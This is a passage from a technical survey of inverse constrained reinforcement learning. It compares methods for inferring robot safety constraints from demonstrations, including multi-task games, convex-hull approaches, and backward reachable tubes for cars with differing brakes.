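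The algorithm also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than the most similar state in the demonstrations. This is meant to stop the agent from entering unfamiliar states because of an optimistic guess about their reward.

The following table shows the results on the four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each with 40 human demonstrations. Each cell gives the average reward followed by the average cost, both over three training runs.

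| Task | SAC, no safety term | 2021 inverse method, two configurations | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point reaches goals | 27.5 / 49.2 | 23.2 / 62.6 and −0.5 / 42.8 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Point circles within boundaries | 58.8 / 392.2 | 28.4 / 177.9 and 8.2 / 34.1 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Car presses buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | 0.3 / 222.0 and −15.8 / 145.9 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
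| Car pushes a box | 1.5 / 245.4 | 0.0 / 203.1 and 1.2 / 178.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower average cost than both versions of the 2021 method on every task. It worked best on the circling task, where it earned slightly more reward than the human. But a variant of the inverse method that keeps a probability distribution over possible constraints had a cost of only 5.5 there, at almost the same reward. With the car, SafeQIL's average reward was negative on both tasks, so much of its safety came from failing to do them. None of its four average costs was below 25, the cost limit that Ray and colleagues used in the original Safety Gym experiments, although the human demonstrators had shown that a cost of zero was possible.

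Little of what SafeQIL learns can be reused in another task, either. Its estimates of future value combine safety with the reward for one task, so they cannot serve as a separate cost in another. The network $\phi$ could be moved to a new task, but it measures resemblance to the old demonstrations, so a new goal in a safe but unvisited part of the arena would look as suspect as a hazard.

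## Learning one safety rule from several tasks

An expert who avoids the lower of two bridges may know that it is dangerous, or she may just prefer the upper one. Liu and colleagues describe the general problem that many combinations of a reward and a constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods simplify the problem by assuming that the learner knows the reward, so they attribute any detour the reward doesn't explain to a constraint. Even then, the demonstrations don't show how far the constraint extends. Three trips over the upper bridge are consistent with a ban on the lower bridge alone or on the whole riverbank around it.

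Watching the same expert pursue another goal can help with both questions. With $\beta$ at 1, a dislike of heights that takes 8 off the value of the lower bridge predicts that she takes the upper route 98% of the time in the original task. A prohibition predicts 100%, so the two explanations are almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose she also has a second goal just across the lower bridge, where the lower route is worth $-2$ and the upper route $-14$ before any dislike is counted. The same dislike reduces the lower route's value to $-10$, so she would take the upper route only 1.8% of the time. A prohibition still predicts 100%. Seeing her take the upper bridge once would therefore favour the prohibition by a factor of about 56, and a single crossing of the lower bridge would refute it.

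A third goal, on the riverbank beside the lower bridge, would test the wider ban. If the expert walks there, the bank is allowed.

All of this assumes that the same rule applies to every task. The extra tasks must also be well chosen. If the goal is beside the upper bridge, the expert has no reason to use the lower one, so we learn nothing new about it. Chou, Berenson and Ozay posed the problem of learning a shared constraint in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), using the example of a car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. Their method generates trajectories that must be unsafe if the demonstrations are nearly optimal, then searches for a set of unsafe states consistent with those trajectories and the safe demonstrations.

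### A game with one constraint and many policies

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the search for a constraint as a game. In the version with one task, the learner knows the nominal reward $r$ and has demonstrations from an expert policy $\pi_E$. $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of a function $f$ over a run of policy $\pi$. The learner wants as much reward as possible, provided that it is at least as safe as the expert under every candidate cost $c$ in a class $\mathcal{F}_c$. Adding a multiplier turns this into

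$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{F}_c}\ \max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \Big[J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c)\Big].$$

The bracket measures the expert's lead over the learner when each unit of cost subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward. Training the policy narrows this lead, and changing the cost function widens it, most effectively by penalising high-reward behaviour that the policy shows and the expert doesn't. The algorithm alternates between these two steps. It trains a policy under the current cost function, limiting the policy's cost to the expert's, and then picks the cost function that best separates the expert from all the policies trained so far.

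Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of these costs leads to a policy that earns as much reward as the expert and has almost as low a true cost. They assume that the true cost belongs to the candidate class and that the expert is safe, though not necessarily optimal. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the algorithm did not recover the exact rule, but its policy earned more than the expert and was just as safe.

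This guarantee covers only the demonstrated task, so an inferred cost can reproduce the expert's behaviour there and be wrong everywhere else. If training encourages varied behaviour, the game also tends to produce a cost that forbids every state the expert did not visit, as unrestricted maximum likelihood does. Such a cost would be a poor guide to a new task.

The multi-task version uses $K$ tasks with different rewards but the same dynamics and safety rule:

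$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{F}_c}\ \min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\ \max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K > 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} G_i(\pi^i, \lambda^i, c).$$

Here $G_i$ is the expert's lead in task $i$, calculated like the bracket in the single-task game but with that task's reward, expert, policy and multiplier. All the tasks share one cost. A false wall may help to explain the first expert's route, but it becomes a bad explanation if the second expert walks through it. The algorithm sets every task's budget to zero and considers only costs under which every expert's expected total is at most zero. Costs here range from $-1$ to 1, so a total of zero can still include some steps with positive cost.

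Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated ant robot in a maze. They made the walls passable but charged a true cost of 1 for each step inside one. The ten tasks started on the left side of the maze and ended at different cells in the rightmost column. The researchers trained the expert policies with the true cost. A network trained on a single task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks did not help, and neither did taking the maximum, which preserves any false wall that appears in even one network. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

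The new policies matched the experts' reward and safety after one round of constraint learning. This is weaker evidence than the recovered maze, because the algorithm starts each policy by copying the demonstrations. All ten tasks also supplied demonstrations, so the experiment shows that shared data can remove false walls, but not whether the learned constraint works on a new task.

### How many tasks are enough?

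A rule is identifiable if only one version of it fits the available behaviour. Kim and colleagues analyse this geometrically, treating each policy as a point in a space with one coordinate per state-action pair. Each coordinate is how often the policy uses that pair. A limit on expected cost is a flat boundary between safe and unsafe policies. If an expert would gain by breaking the rule, its policy lies on that boundary. Determining the boundary generally takes as many points as there are coordinates, just as two points determine a line in two dimensions.

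Identifying the true cost in this way, up to its scale, therefore takes as many experts as there are state-action pairs. For a 10-by-10 grid with four possible moves, that means 400 experts. They must all be optimal, and no expert's pattern of visits may be a mixture of the others'. Kim and colleagues consider this goal too demanding. The learner must know the cost everywhere, although a robot only needs to know it where some task might lead it.

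They prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution and a finite set of candidate costs. The number of tasks that suffices is of the order of

$$\log\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{F}_c|}{\delta}\right)\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{F}_c|$ is the number of candidates, $T$ is the length of a run, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated estimation error and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With $\delta$ at 0.05, going from a thousand candidates to a million less than doubles the number of tasks, whereas halving the tolerated error quadruples it. Under this condition, the learned constraint gives policies that are nearly as safe and nearly as rewarding as the experts', on average over new tasks from the same distribution. An unusual task could still lead to an unsafe policy without violating the theorem.

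### Staying within demonstrated behaviour

The multi-task game needs the nominal reward for every task. These rewards are hard to know for recorded drivers, since one may be in a hurry and another may prefer gentle turns. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes CoCoRL, which does not need the rewards. It requires only that the demonstrated policies are safe under the same rules.

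The designer first chooses a list of features, such as whether the car is speeding or is too close to another vehicle. Each has a value between 0 and 1 at every step. The method assumes that every true cost is a weighted sum of these features, but it doesn't need to know the weights, the budgets or even the number of rules. It summarises each policy by its feature expectations, the expected discounted totals of the features:

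$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{f}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. CoCoRL then accepts any policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the demonstrators':

$$\mathcal{S} = \Big\{\pi : \mathbf{f}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, \mathbf{f}(\pi_i^*),\quad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1\Big\}.$$

These averages fill the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. A policy's expected cost is a weighted sum of its feature expectations, so a policy in the hull has an expected cost equal to the same average of the demonstrators' expected costs. If each of those costs is within the budget, their average is too, so the policy is guaranteed to be safe.

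For example, we can describe drivers by their expected seconds of speeding and of following too closely, ignoring discounting. The values of three safe drivers, $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, form a triangle. A new policy with the value $(1,2)$ is inside the triangle, so it must be safe. The method excludes a policy with the value $(3,3)$ because it is outside. This exclusion is unnecessary if the true rules allow four seconds of each behaviour, since the policy is then safe. But the demonstrations also fit a rule that allows four seconds in total, which would make the policy unsafe.

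Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set of policies larger than the hull can be guaranteed safe from the same information. For every policy outside the hull, some set of rules is consistent with all the demonstrations and makes that policy unsafe.

For a new task, CoCoRL converts the sides of the hull into costs and budgets. In the example, neither total can be negative, and their sum can't exceed 4. An ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the best policy under the new reward. The reward lost to caution falls to zero as demonstrations accumulate if the demonstrators are optimal or close to it, rewards are also weighted sums of the features, and new tasks resemble the old ones. When the feature expectations are estimated from recorded runs, the safety guarantee allows for a small excess over the budget and a small chance of failure,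 both of which shrink with more runs.

CoCoRL produced safe policies for new sets of goals in simulated 10-by-10 grids. Each grid had 20 goals and limits on how often the agent could enter 10 of the cells. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did not produce safe policies for these new goals, even though one of them was given the demonstrators' task rewards.

In a driving test at a four-way intersection, CoCoRL learned from demonstrations of left and right turns only and then had to drive straight ahead. It stayed safe and earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes failed to find any policy inside the hull. The car then fell back on a controller that stopped before the intersection and earned no reward, which accounts for part of the good safety record. The demonstrations were synthetic, so the test gives little evidence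 of how well real drivers would satisfy the method's assumptions.

Kim and colleagues object that the method forces a learner to replay old behaviour, which could make it perform very badly on a new task. This did not happen in the driving experiment, where mixtures of turning drivers left enough room for driving straight. The objection is stronger when the features record visits to individual cells. If no demonstrator entered a cell, no average of their visits includes it, so the learner cannot reach a new goal there. Broader features allow more generalisation, but the guarantee may not hold if they omit something the safety rule depends on. For example, a hull built from speed and distance does not stop the learner from breaking a rule about wet roads.

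### Separating the task from the rule

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) presents transferable constraint learning, an algorithm meant to learn a reusable constraint. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a total reward $r$ that explains the demonstrations, and splits $r$ into a task part $r_p$ and a remainder $r_c$. The inferred cost is $-r_c$.

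A total reward can be split into a task part and a safety part in endless ways, so the designer must restrict the task part. In the tray-carrying experiment, a robot moves an object on a tray to a goal without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. Jang and colleagues allowed the task reward to depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal. For example, the total reward might be 1 at the goal with a level object and $-4$ with a tilted one. The positions are the same in both cases, so the task part must be too. If the task part is 1, the remainder is 0 for the level object and $-5$ for the tilted one, so tilting has an inferred cost of 5.

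The algorithm tries to explain as much as possible with the task part. It chooses both parts by solving

$$\max_{r_p,\, r_c}\ \Big[\min_{\pi} J_{\text{IRL}}(r_p + r_c, \pi)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_p(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The first term favours a total reward that explains the demonstrations. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actions of two policies, $\pi_p$, which follows only the task part of the reward, and $\pi$, which follows the total reward. Keeping this divergence small limits the rest of the reward to what the task part cannot explain.

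For a new task, the designer supplies a new reward and keeps the inferred cost as a constraint on each step. The limit is the highest inferred cost of any step in the demonstrations, so every demonstrated step remains acceptable. However, one careless step in the data could loosen the limit everywhere.

Jang and colleagues compared the algorithm with five others in simulated tray-carrying, wiping and wall-following. They report 6,000 test environments across the three tasks in their introduction, but 6,000 for tray-carrying alone in their description of the set-up. In tray-carrying, the learner saw 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and was then tested with three types of object. Half of the test environments had start and goal positions like those in the demonstrations, and the other half had random ones. In new scenarios, the algorithm's success rate was up to 72% higher than the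 next best method's. Jang and colleagues also tried the algorithm on a physical Panda robot arm, in tray-carrying and wall-following.

These tests change the objects and positions but keep the kind of task the same. The algorithm also doesn't distinguish a prohibition from a habit. If every demonstrator carries the tray slowly and speed is not among the task features, the learned cost can penalise moving fast. The method relies on the designer to specify in advance what the task reward could depend on, whereas in the bridge example a second goal helped to separate prohibition from habit.

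### When a penalty can replace a constraint

Since Jang and colleagues begin with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, one might ask whether learning a constraint needs a separate kind of algorithm at all. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for one task it often doesn't. Their argument concerns the multiplier in the single-task game. If the class of candidate costs contains every positive multiple of each cost, then choosing $c$ and multiplying it by $\lambda$ is the same as choosing a larger or smaller cost in the first place. The game reduces to

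$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{F}_c}\ \min_{\pi}\ \Big[J(\pi_E,\, r - c) - J(\pi,\, r - c)\Big],$$

which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a known reward added. A neural network with no upper limit on its output can represent such costs, whereas the classifier in the 2021 inverse constrained method cannot, because its costs never exceed 1.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the simpler approach on five simulated robots, mostly with limits on horizontal position. They measured how often the agent broke the rule during an episode and how much reward it collected before the first violation. A basic version compared well with an implementation of the 2021 inverse constrained method. A version with three additional training techniques earned significantly more reward on all four summary statistics and broke the rule significantly less often on three of them. The most useful technique was a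 penalty on costs assigned to the expert's behaviour.

In another test with HalfCheetah, 20%, 50% or 80% of the supposedly expert trajectories contained violations, yet both methods produced policies that almost never broke the rule. This is surprising because a single violation makes the exact maximum-likelihood method fail, and it suggests that the neural versions can tolerate violations better.

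The experiments show that a well-tuned method without a multiplier can compete on one task, but they don't show that the multiplier itself was harmful. Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with soft actor-critic, while the older implementation used proximal policy optimisation. Their attempt to rebuild the older method with soft actor-critic performed poorly. Results also varied widely between training runs.

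However, a single penalty may not work across several tasks. Lindner and colleagues prove that two demonstrators can be optimal under the same constraint even though no single penalty added to their rewards makes both optimal. This can happen in the earlier choice between a safe action and a risky one with an expected cost of 0.3. Under a budget of 0.1, the best policy takes the risky action one time in three, both in a task where the risky and safe rewards are 10 and 7 and in a second task where they are 16 and 7.

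Without a constraint, mixing two actions is optimal only if they are equally good. The penalty for the risky action would have to exceed that for the safe one by exactly 3 in the first task and exactly 9 in the second, so no fixed penalty works for both. A single cost can work if each task has its own multiplier. For example, a cost of 0.3 gives 3 with a multiplier of 10 and 9 with a multiplier of 30. Kim and colleagues point out that their game avoids the impossibility result for this reason. Lindner and colleagues' driving tests are also consistent with this argument. Penalties learned by inverse reinforcement learning led to many more violations when the task reward changed, probably because they were no longer the right size.

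Even a correct penalty may permit unsafe behaviour. If a penalty makes the one-in-three mixture optimal, taking the risky action every time is also optimal. Using this idea, Lindner and colleagues also show that in some constrained problems, every reward consistent with the expert's behaviour has unsafe optimal policies too.

#### Carrying a penalty into a new environment

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares learning a penalty with learning a hard constraint. It calls the penalty a reward correction and illustrates its weakness with two paths. The first earns 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and the second earns 1 and is safe. The expert takes the second. A correction of $-1.5$ at the unsafe state explains this choice, because it reduces the value of the first path to 0.5. In a new environment,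 the first path earns 2.5 and the second earns 0.5. With the same correction, the first path is now worth 1, so the agent takes it despite the unsafe state. A hard constraint that forbids the unsafe state would still exclude the first path, however much it earned.

Yue and colleagues prove that a cost inferred under a hard constraint keeps the agent in the new environment out of state-action pairs that would have been profitable violations in both the old environment and the new one. The guarantee does not cover dangers the original expert had no reason to approach. It also does not hold for a soft constraint, because a budget above zero lets a policy visit any state if it does so rarely enough. Yue and colleagues argue that an inferred cost is still more reliable than a correction for soft constraints, because changes in the reward don't affect it in the same way.

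The experiments used four small grids. The original environments gave a reward of 1 at the goal and replaced 5% of the agent's actions with random ones. The new environments raised the reward to between 2 and 15 and the share of random actions to 10%. The corrections led to unsafe policies in the new environments, while the inferred costs led to safe policies that earned about as much as the expert. But the corrections were easier to learn. The upper bound on the number of samples needed is larger for the inferred costs than for the corrections by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 100 for a discount factor of 0.9, ignoring other constants in the bounds.

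Hugessen and colleagues argue that their simpler method transfers to new tasks just as well. The learned penalty is proportional to a cost, so a designer can reuse that cost as a constraint and let the algorithm find a new multiplier for the new task. The failures that Yue and colleagues observed don't contradict this, because they came from keeping the size of the penalty fixed. The proposal is sensible, but Hugessen and colleagues tested their costs only in the environments where they learned them. Using such a cost as a hard constraint could also be difficult, because small false costs on safe states can make a budget of zero unattainable, as in the 2021 method.

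#### What an inferred reward must get right

Transfer is also difficult when the learner knows the safety rule but has to infer the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study this case in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and prove that an inferred reward is certain to work under new dynamics and constraints only if it differs from the true reward by the same constant for every state and action.

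Behaviour in one environment rarely gives that much information. One reason is potential shaping, a change to the reward function that adds reward when the agent enters certain states and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. Suppose a robot receives an extra 10 for going through a door into a room and loses 10 when it comes out. With no discounting and a task that ends outside the room, these amounts cancel and the best policy stays the same. But if someone locks the door and the reward table still gives 10 for the action "go through the door", the robot can collect it repeatedly without entering the room.

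In unconstrained problems, the maximum-entropy model narrows the possible rewards to those that differ only by potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that safety constraints generally remove this guarantee. In the risky-action example, an expert with a budget of 0.1 takes the action one time in three whether its reward is 10 or 16, so the behaviour doesn't reveal how much the expert values the action.

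They also prove that a constrained problem with a suitable bonus for varied behaviour has exactly the same solution as an unconstrained one with the right penalty in its reward. They warn against ignoring the constraint and inferring only the combined reward when the dynamics or the constraints may change, because the penalty that was right in the original environment may be wrong in the new one.

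Several tasks in one environment do not remove the uncertainty about dynamics, because every expert acts under the same dynamics. Experts in different environments can help. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that earlier work guaranteed transfer from two experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics, assuming the learner has full access to their policies.

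## Why a learned constraint depends on the body and dynamics it came from

A careful agent reacts to a danger before reaching it, and how early it must react depends on its body. Demonstrations therefore reflect both where the danger is and what the demonstrator could do to avoid it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) argues that inverse constrained reinforcement learning does not separate the two. If this is right, an inferred constraint depends partly on the robot that supplied the data, even when the underlying rule is the same for every robot.

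### The wall and the stopping distance

Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall at speed $v$, and its brakes reduce its speed by $b$ metres per second every second. The car needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop. At 10 metres per second, a car with $b = 5$ needs 10 metres and a car with $b = 2$ needs 25.

The failure set, $\mathcal{F}$, contains the states in which the accident has already happened. Here the accident is hitting the wall, and the set is the same for both cars. The backward reachable tube, $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal{F})$, contains every state from which the car can no longer avoid the accident, including the failure set itself, and it differs between the cars. At 10 metres per second and 15 metres from the wall, the car with good brakes can still stop, but the other cannot and is already in its tube.

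Engineers can calculate the tube with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which treats control as a game. The controller tries to keep the system away from the failure set, while a disturbance, such as wind, pushes it closer. Each state receives a value $V$, which measures how close the system comes to failure if both sides play as well as possible. A negative value means that failure is inevitable. For the braking car with no disturbance and a distance $d$ to the wall,

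$$V(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2b} .$$

At 15 metres and 10 metres per second, $V$ is 5 for the car with good brakes and $-10$ for the other.

A safe demonstration never enters the demonstrator's own tube, because a crash would follow. Recordings at 10 metres per second therefore never show the first car within 10 metres of the wall or the second within 25 metres, so neither set shows where the wall begins. Recordings of a slow car do include positions close to the wall, but a learner that scores each combination of position and speed separately does not apply that information to a fast car.

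### Two rules with the same best policies

Qadri and colleagues first prove a lemma that, for any reward, an expert who must avoid the failure set has exactly the same optimal policies as one who must avoid the tube. Every path from the tube leads to failure, so a policy that never enters the failure set never enters the tube. The tube contains the failure set, so avoiding the tube also avoids the failure set. The two rules therefore permit the same policies.

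The argument also applies to every set between the two. For a car with $b = 5$ travelling at 10 metres per second, forbidding the last 3 metres before the wall has the same effect as forbidding the last 10, so we cannot tell from perfectly safe demonstrations which rule the expert had in mind.

*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) had already used this equivalence to simulate experts for testing constraint inference. It added a controller that kept the experts out of the tube around each forbidden region. Adding the controller did not change the set of feasible solutions.

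The lemma requires a hard constraint. Suppose a policy runs into a hazard in one run out of ten, and each of those runs has 20 steps in which the collision is already inevitable, followed by 5 steps inside the hazard. If each forbidden step costs 1, the expected cost is 0.5 when only the hazard counts and 2.5 when the whole tube counts. A budget of 1 would therefore allow the policy only if the cost is limited to the hazard. A designer who uses a learned tube with a budget above zero cannot keep the budget that was right for the failure set.

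### Why the learner marks the whole tube

The lemma shows that many sets fit the demonstrations equally well. Qadri and colleagues' main theorem shows that an idealised learner picks the largest of them, the tube. They analyse one round of a single-task version of the game from Kim and colleagues. The expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, which favours varied behaviour, while obeying the rule. The learner starts with a cost of zero everywhere, so its first policy, $\hat\pi_0$, maximises the same objective without any rule. The learner then looks for the cost function that best separates the states visited by the two policies:

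$$\hat c_1 = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{s^+ \sim \hat\pi_0,\ s^- \sim \pi^E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(c(s^+) - c(s^-)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Up to an added constant, the solution is

$$\hat c_1(s) = \log \frac{\text{share of time the learner spends in } s}{\text{share of time the expert spends in } s} .$$

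If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert spends 1%, the cost is $\log 2$, or about 0.7. If the expert never goes there, the cost is infinite. The expert never enters the tube but the unconstrained learner does, so every state in the tube has infinite cost, and by the theorem no other state does.

That last claim depends on strong assumptions. The solver must be exact, and the learner must be free to choose any function of the state, although a real network cannot output infinity. The expert must also visit every safe state at least occasionally, which the theorem ensures through an entropy bonus that makes the expert try every safe option. Few human demonstrators behave this way, although Qadri and colleagues describe their assumptions as fairly mild. If the demonstrators skip a safe state that the learner's first policy visits, that state also receives infinite cost.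 The tube is therefore the best result to expect from this procedure, and real data will usually add false restrictions.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies the theorem and has the same limit. A control barrier function marks a region that a controller can keep a robot inside. The method learns this function from demonstrations, modelling the expert as a known reference controller with a safety correction. If the expert departs from that controller for reasons unrelated to safety, the method classifies the safe states that the expert skipped as forbidden. Learning a tube is useful here because a controller has to act while it can still avoid failure, but the tube is only useful as long as the robot moves like the demonstrator.

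### An agile car and a sluggish car

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory with two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. Each car's state was its position and heading. Both cars had a nominal forward speed of 0.6, and a disturbance could push them at up to 0.6 in each of two directions. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For the sluggish car, both limits were 0.7.

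When facing the obstacle, the agile car can back away even against the strongest possible push, because it can reverse at 0.9 and the push is at most about 0.85. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so a strong push carries it into the obstacle unless it turns away in time.

The researchers used proximal policy optimisation to train expert policies that knew where the obstacle was, and collected about 150 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They made a separate dataset for each car and gave it to Kim and colleagues' algorithm, which had to infer the constraint without knowing the obstacle's position. For comparison, they calculated each car's true tube on a three-dimensional grid with 200 points per dimension.

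The sluggish car had a visibly larger tube than the agile car, and its inferred constraint was also larger. Each inferred constraint resembled its car's tube. The evidence for this match is mainly visual, because Qadri and colleagues label their classification scores as comparisons with the obstacle, not the tubes. They attribute the errors to states that the demonstrations covered poorly. Better coverage would have taken a lot of computation, because the algorithm trains a new policy for every task.

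The experiment supports the theory in a favourable setting, with one round obstacle and a state of only three numbers. It also suggests why earlier studies could miss the effect. An agile robot's tube is hardly larger than the failure set, so an experiment with such a robot seems to recover the obstacle itself, and Qadri and colleagues note that agile systems are common in this literature. Agility may also partly explain why the wall that Anwar and colleagues inferred from Ant worked for other robots.

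### Moving the constraint to another car

Qadri and colleagues conclude that neither car can successfully use the other's constraint. In the braking example, however, transferring the constraint fails differently in each direction, and in one direction it need not fail at all. The table shows what happens at 10 metres per second when each car uses its own tube or the other's as its constraint. One column is for a policy optimised over the whole run, and the other is for a filter that brakes fully only when the car is about to enter the forbidden zone.

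| Constraint learned from | Car that uses it | Policy optimised over the whole run | Filter that acts at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 5$ | $b = 5$ | Brakes by 10 m, stops | Brakes at 10 m, stops |
| $b = 5$ | $b = 2$ | Brakes by 25 m, stops | Brakes at 10 m, hits the wall at 7.7 m/s |
| $b = 2$ | $b = 5$ | Brakes by 25 m, stops | Brakes at 25 m, stops |
| $b = 2$ | $b = 2$ | Brakes by 25 m, stops | Brakes at 25 m, stops |

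When the car with good brakes uses the other car's constraint, it is safe but slower than it needs to be. At 10 metres from the wall, the constraint limits it to 6.3 metres per second, although it could safely travel at 10. Retraining doesn't help, because the constraint forbids the faster approach. Qadri and colleagues expect this excess caution to show up in measures such as path length, because the agile car takes wide detours around an obstacle it could pass closely.

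In the opposite direction, Qadri and colleagues warn that the agile car's constraint is too small for the sluggish car, which will probably enter states from which it cannot recover and hit the obstacle while it is learning. The filter in the table fails for exactly this reason. By their own lemma, however, the final policy can still be safe. The sets are nested:

$$\mathcal{F} \subseteq \mathrm{BRT}_{\text{agile}}(\mathcal{F}) \subseteq \mathrm{BRT}_{\text{sluggish}}(\mathcal{F}) .$$

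To stay out of the agile car's zone for the whole run, the sluggish car must also stay out of its own zone, so it has to start braking at least 25 metres from the wall. A hard constraint on any set that contains the wall and lies within the sluggish car's zone permits the same policies for that car. The agile car's constraint is therefore adequate for the sluggish car and doesn't reduce its reward, provided that the training horizon is long enough.

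A sluggish car that makes ten decisions per second and needs five seconds to stop must begin braking 50 steps before a collision. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 50 steps away still counts for 61% of its cost. With a factor of 0.9, it counts for only 0.5%, and the car has little reason to brake in time. The car also has accidents while it learns, which are harmless in a simulator but would rule out training a physical car this way.

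Qadri and colleagues infer what happens when a constraint is transferred from the shapes of the sets. They report no results from policies trained with a transferred constraint, so the asymmetry is derived for exact sets, not observed in experiments with learned ones.

The nesting also requires the agile car to be able to do everything the sluggish car can, but real robots often differ in several ways at once. If one robot brakes well but steers badly and another does the reverse, each can escape from some states that trap the other. Reusing either robot's tube for the other then forbids some safe states, though it still covers the obstacle. Size causes a more basic problem, because a wide robot touches an obstacle when its centre is still some distance away. If the state records only the centre, even the failure set changes with the body.

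### Recovering the wall itself

Learning the failure set would avoid these problems, because a tube could then be computed for each new robot. Qadri and colleagues propose two ways to learn something closer to the failure set but test neither.

One way to reduce this dependence is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. A constraint on position alone cannot express "too fast for this distance", so it cannot encode a particular car's stopping distance at each speed. Anwar and colleagues' test on Point, which kept only the horizontal coordinates, comes close to a trial of this idea. The demonstrations must also include slow approaches. If every demonstrator approaches the wall at 10 metres per second, the data will contain no examples from the last few metres, and a learner given only positions will forbid them at every speed. Qadri and colleagues add that the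 new robot must be able to match the expert's behaviour in terms of the chosen features. The features must also be sufficient to express the rule, and position alone is not sufficient for a speed limit.

Their other proposal is to gather demonstrations from several bodies, learn a constraint for each, and take the minimum:

$$\hat c(s) = \min_i\ \hat c_i(s) .$$

A state then counts as unsafe only if it is unsafe for every body, so the learned constraint is the intersection of the tubes, all of which contain the failure set. In the braking example, the intersection of the 10-metre and 25-metre zones is the 10-metre zone, so the sluggish car contributes nothing. When the tubes are nested like this, the result is no better than the most agile body's constraint. Bodies with different strengths are more useful. If one robot escapes by braking and another by steering, the intersection keeps only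 the states in which both manoeuvres fail.

Taking the minimum also means that a space counts as free if any one network marks it as free. This removes false walls, but it also leaves a hole in a real wall if one network misses the danger there. If each of five networks has an independent 5% chance of missing a particular dangerous spot, the chance that the combined constraint misses it is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. These holes are worse for safety than false walls, and adding more bodies makes them more likely.

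Research on rewards provides some indirect support for using several bodies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on the earlier transfer results for experts with different dynamics. Its algorithm first cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then chooses the dynamics that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In the paper's experiments, this greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. A similar strategy seems sensible for constraints, since a second sluggish car adds nothing in the braking example. However, the paper's guarantees apply to rewards and do not address the problem of holes in a wall.

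#### Subtracting the stopping distance

If the learner knows the demonstrator's dynamics, it can also correct for them directly. An observer who sees a car with $b = 5$ start emergency braking at 10 metres per second can place the wall 10 metres ahead. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reasoning in an online method. A safety filter is a program that changes a robot's intended action when the action would be unsafe. The method uses the structure of the filter to infer the constraint from other robots' filtered actions. Nguyen and colleagues gave sufficient conditions for the inference to work, proved that it converges, and tested it in simulation and on four-legged robots.

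The correction is only as accurate as the observer's knowledge of the dynamics. If the observer wrongly believes that the car brakes at 2, they will infer from the same observation that the wall is 25 metres ahead, 15 metres beyond its real position.

The optimality conditions that Zhang and colleagues use can also separate a rule from a stopping distance. When the form of the rule is known, the conditions use separate multipliers for the dynamics and the constraint. The dynamics can then account for the early braking, and the constraint has to account only for the car not passing the wall. In their neural version, they replace the conditions for a whole trajectory with an approximation for individual transitions, because the full conditions link neighbouring steps and are awkward to train on random batches. This probably weakens the separation, since the reason for braking at one step may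 lie many steps ahead.

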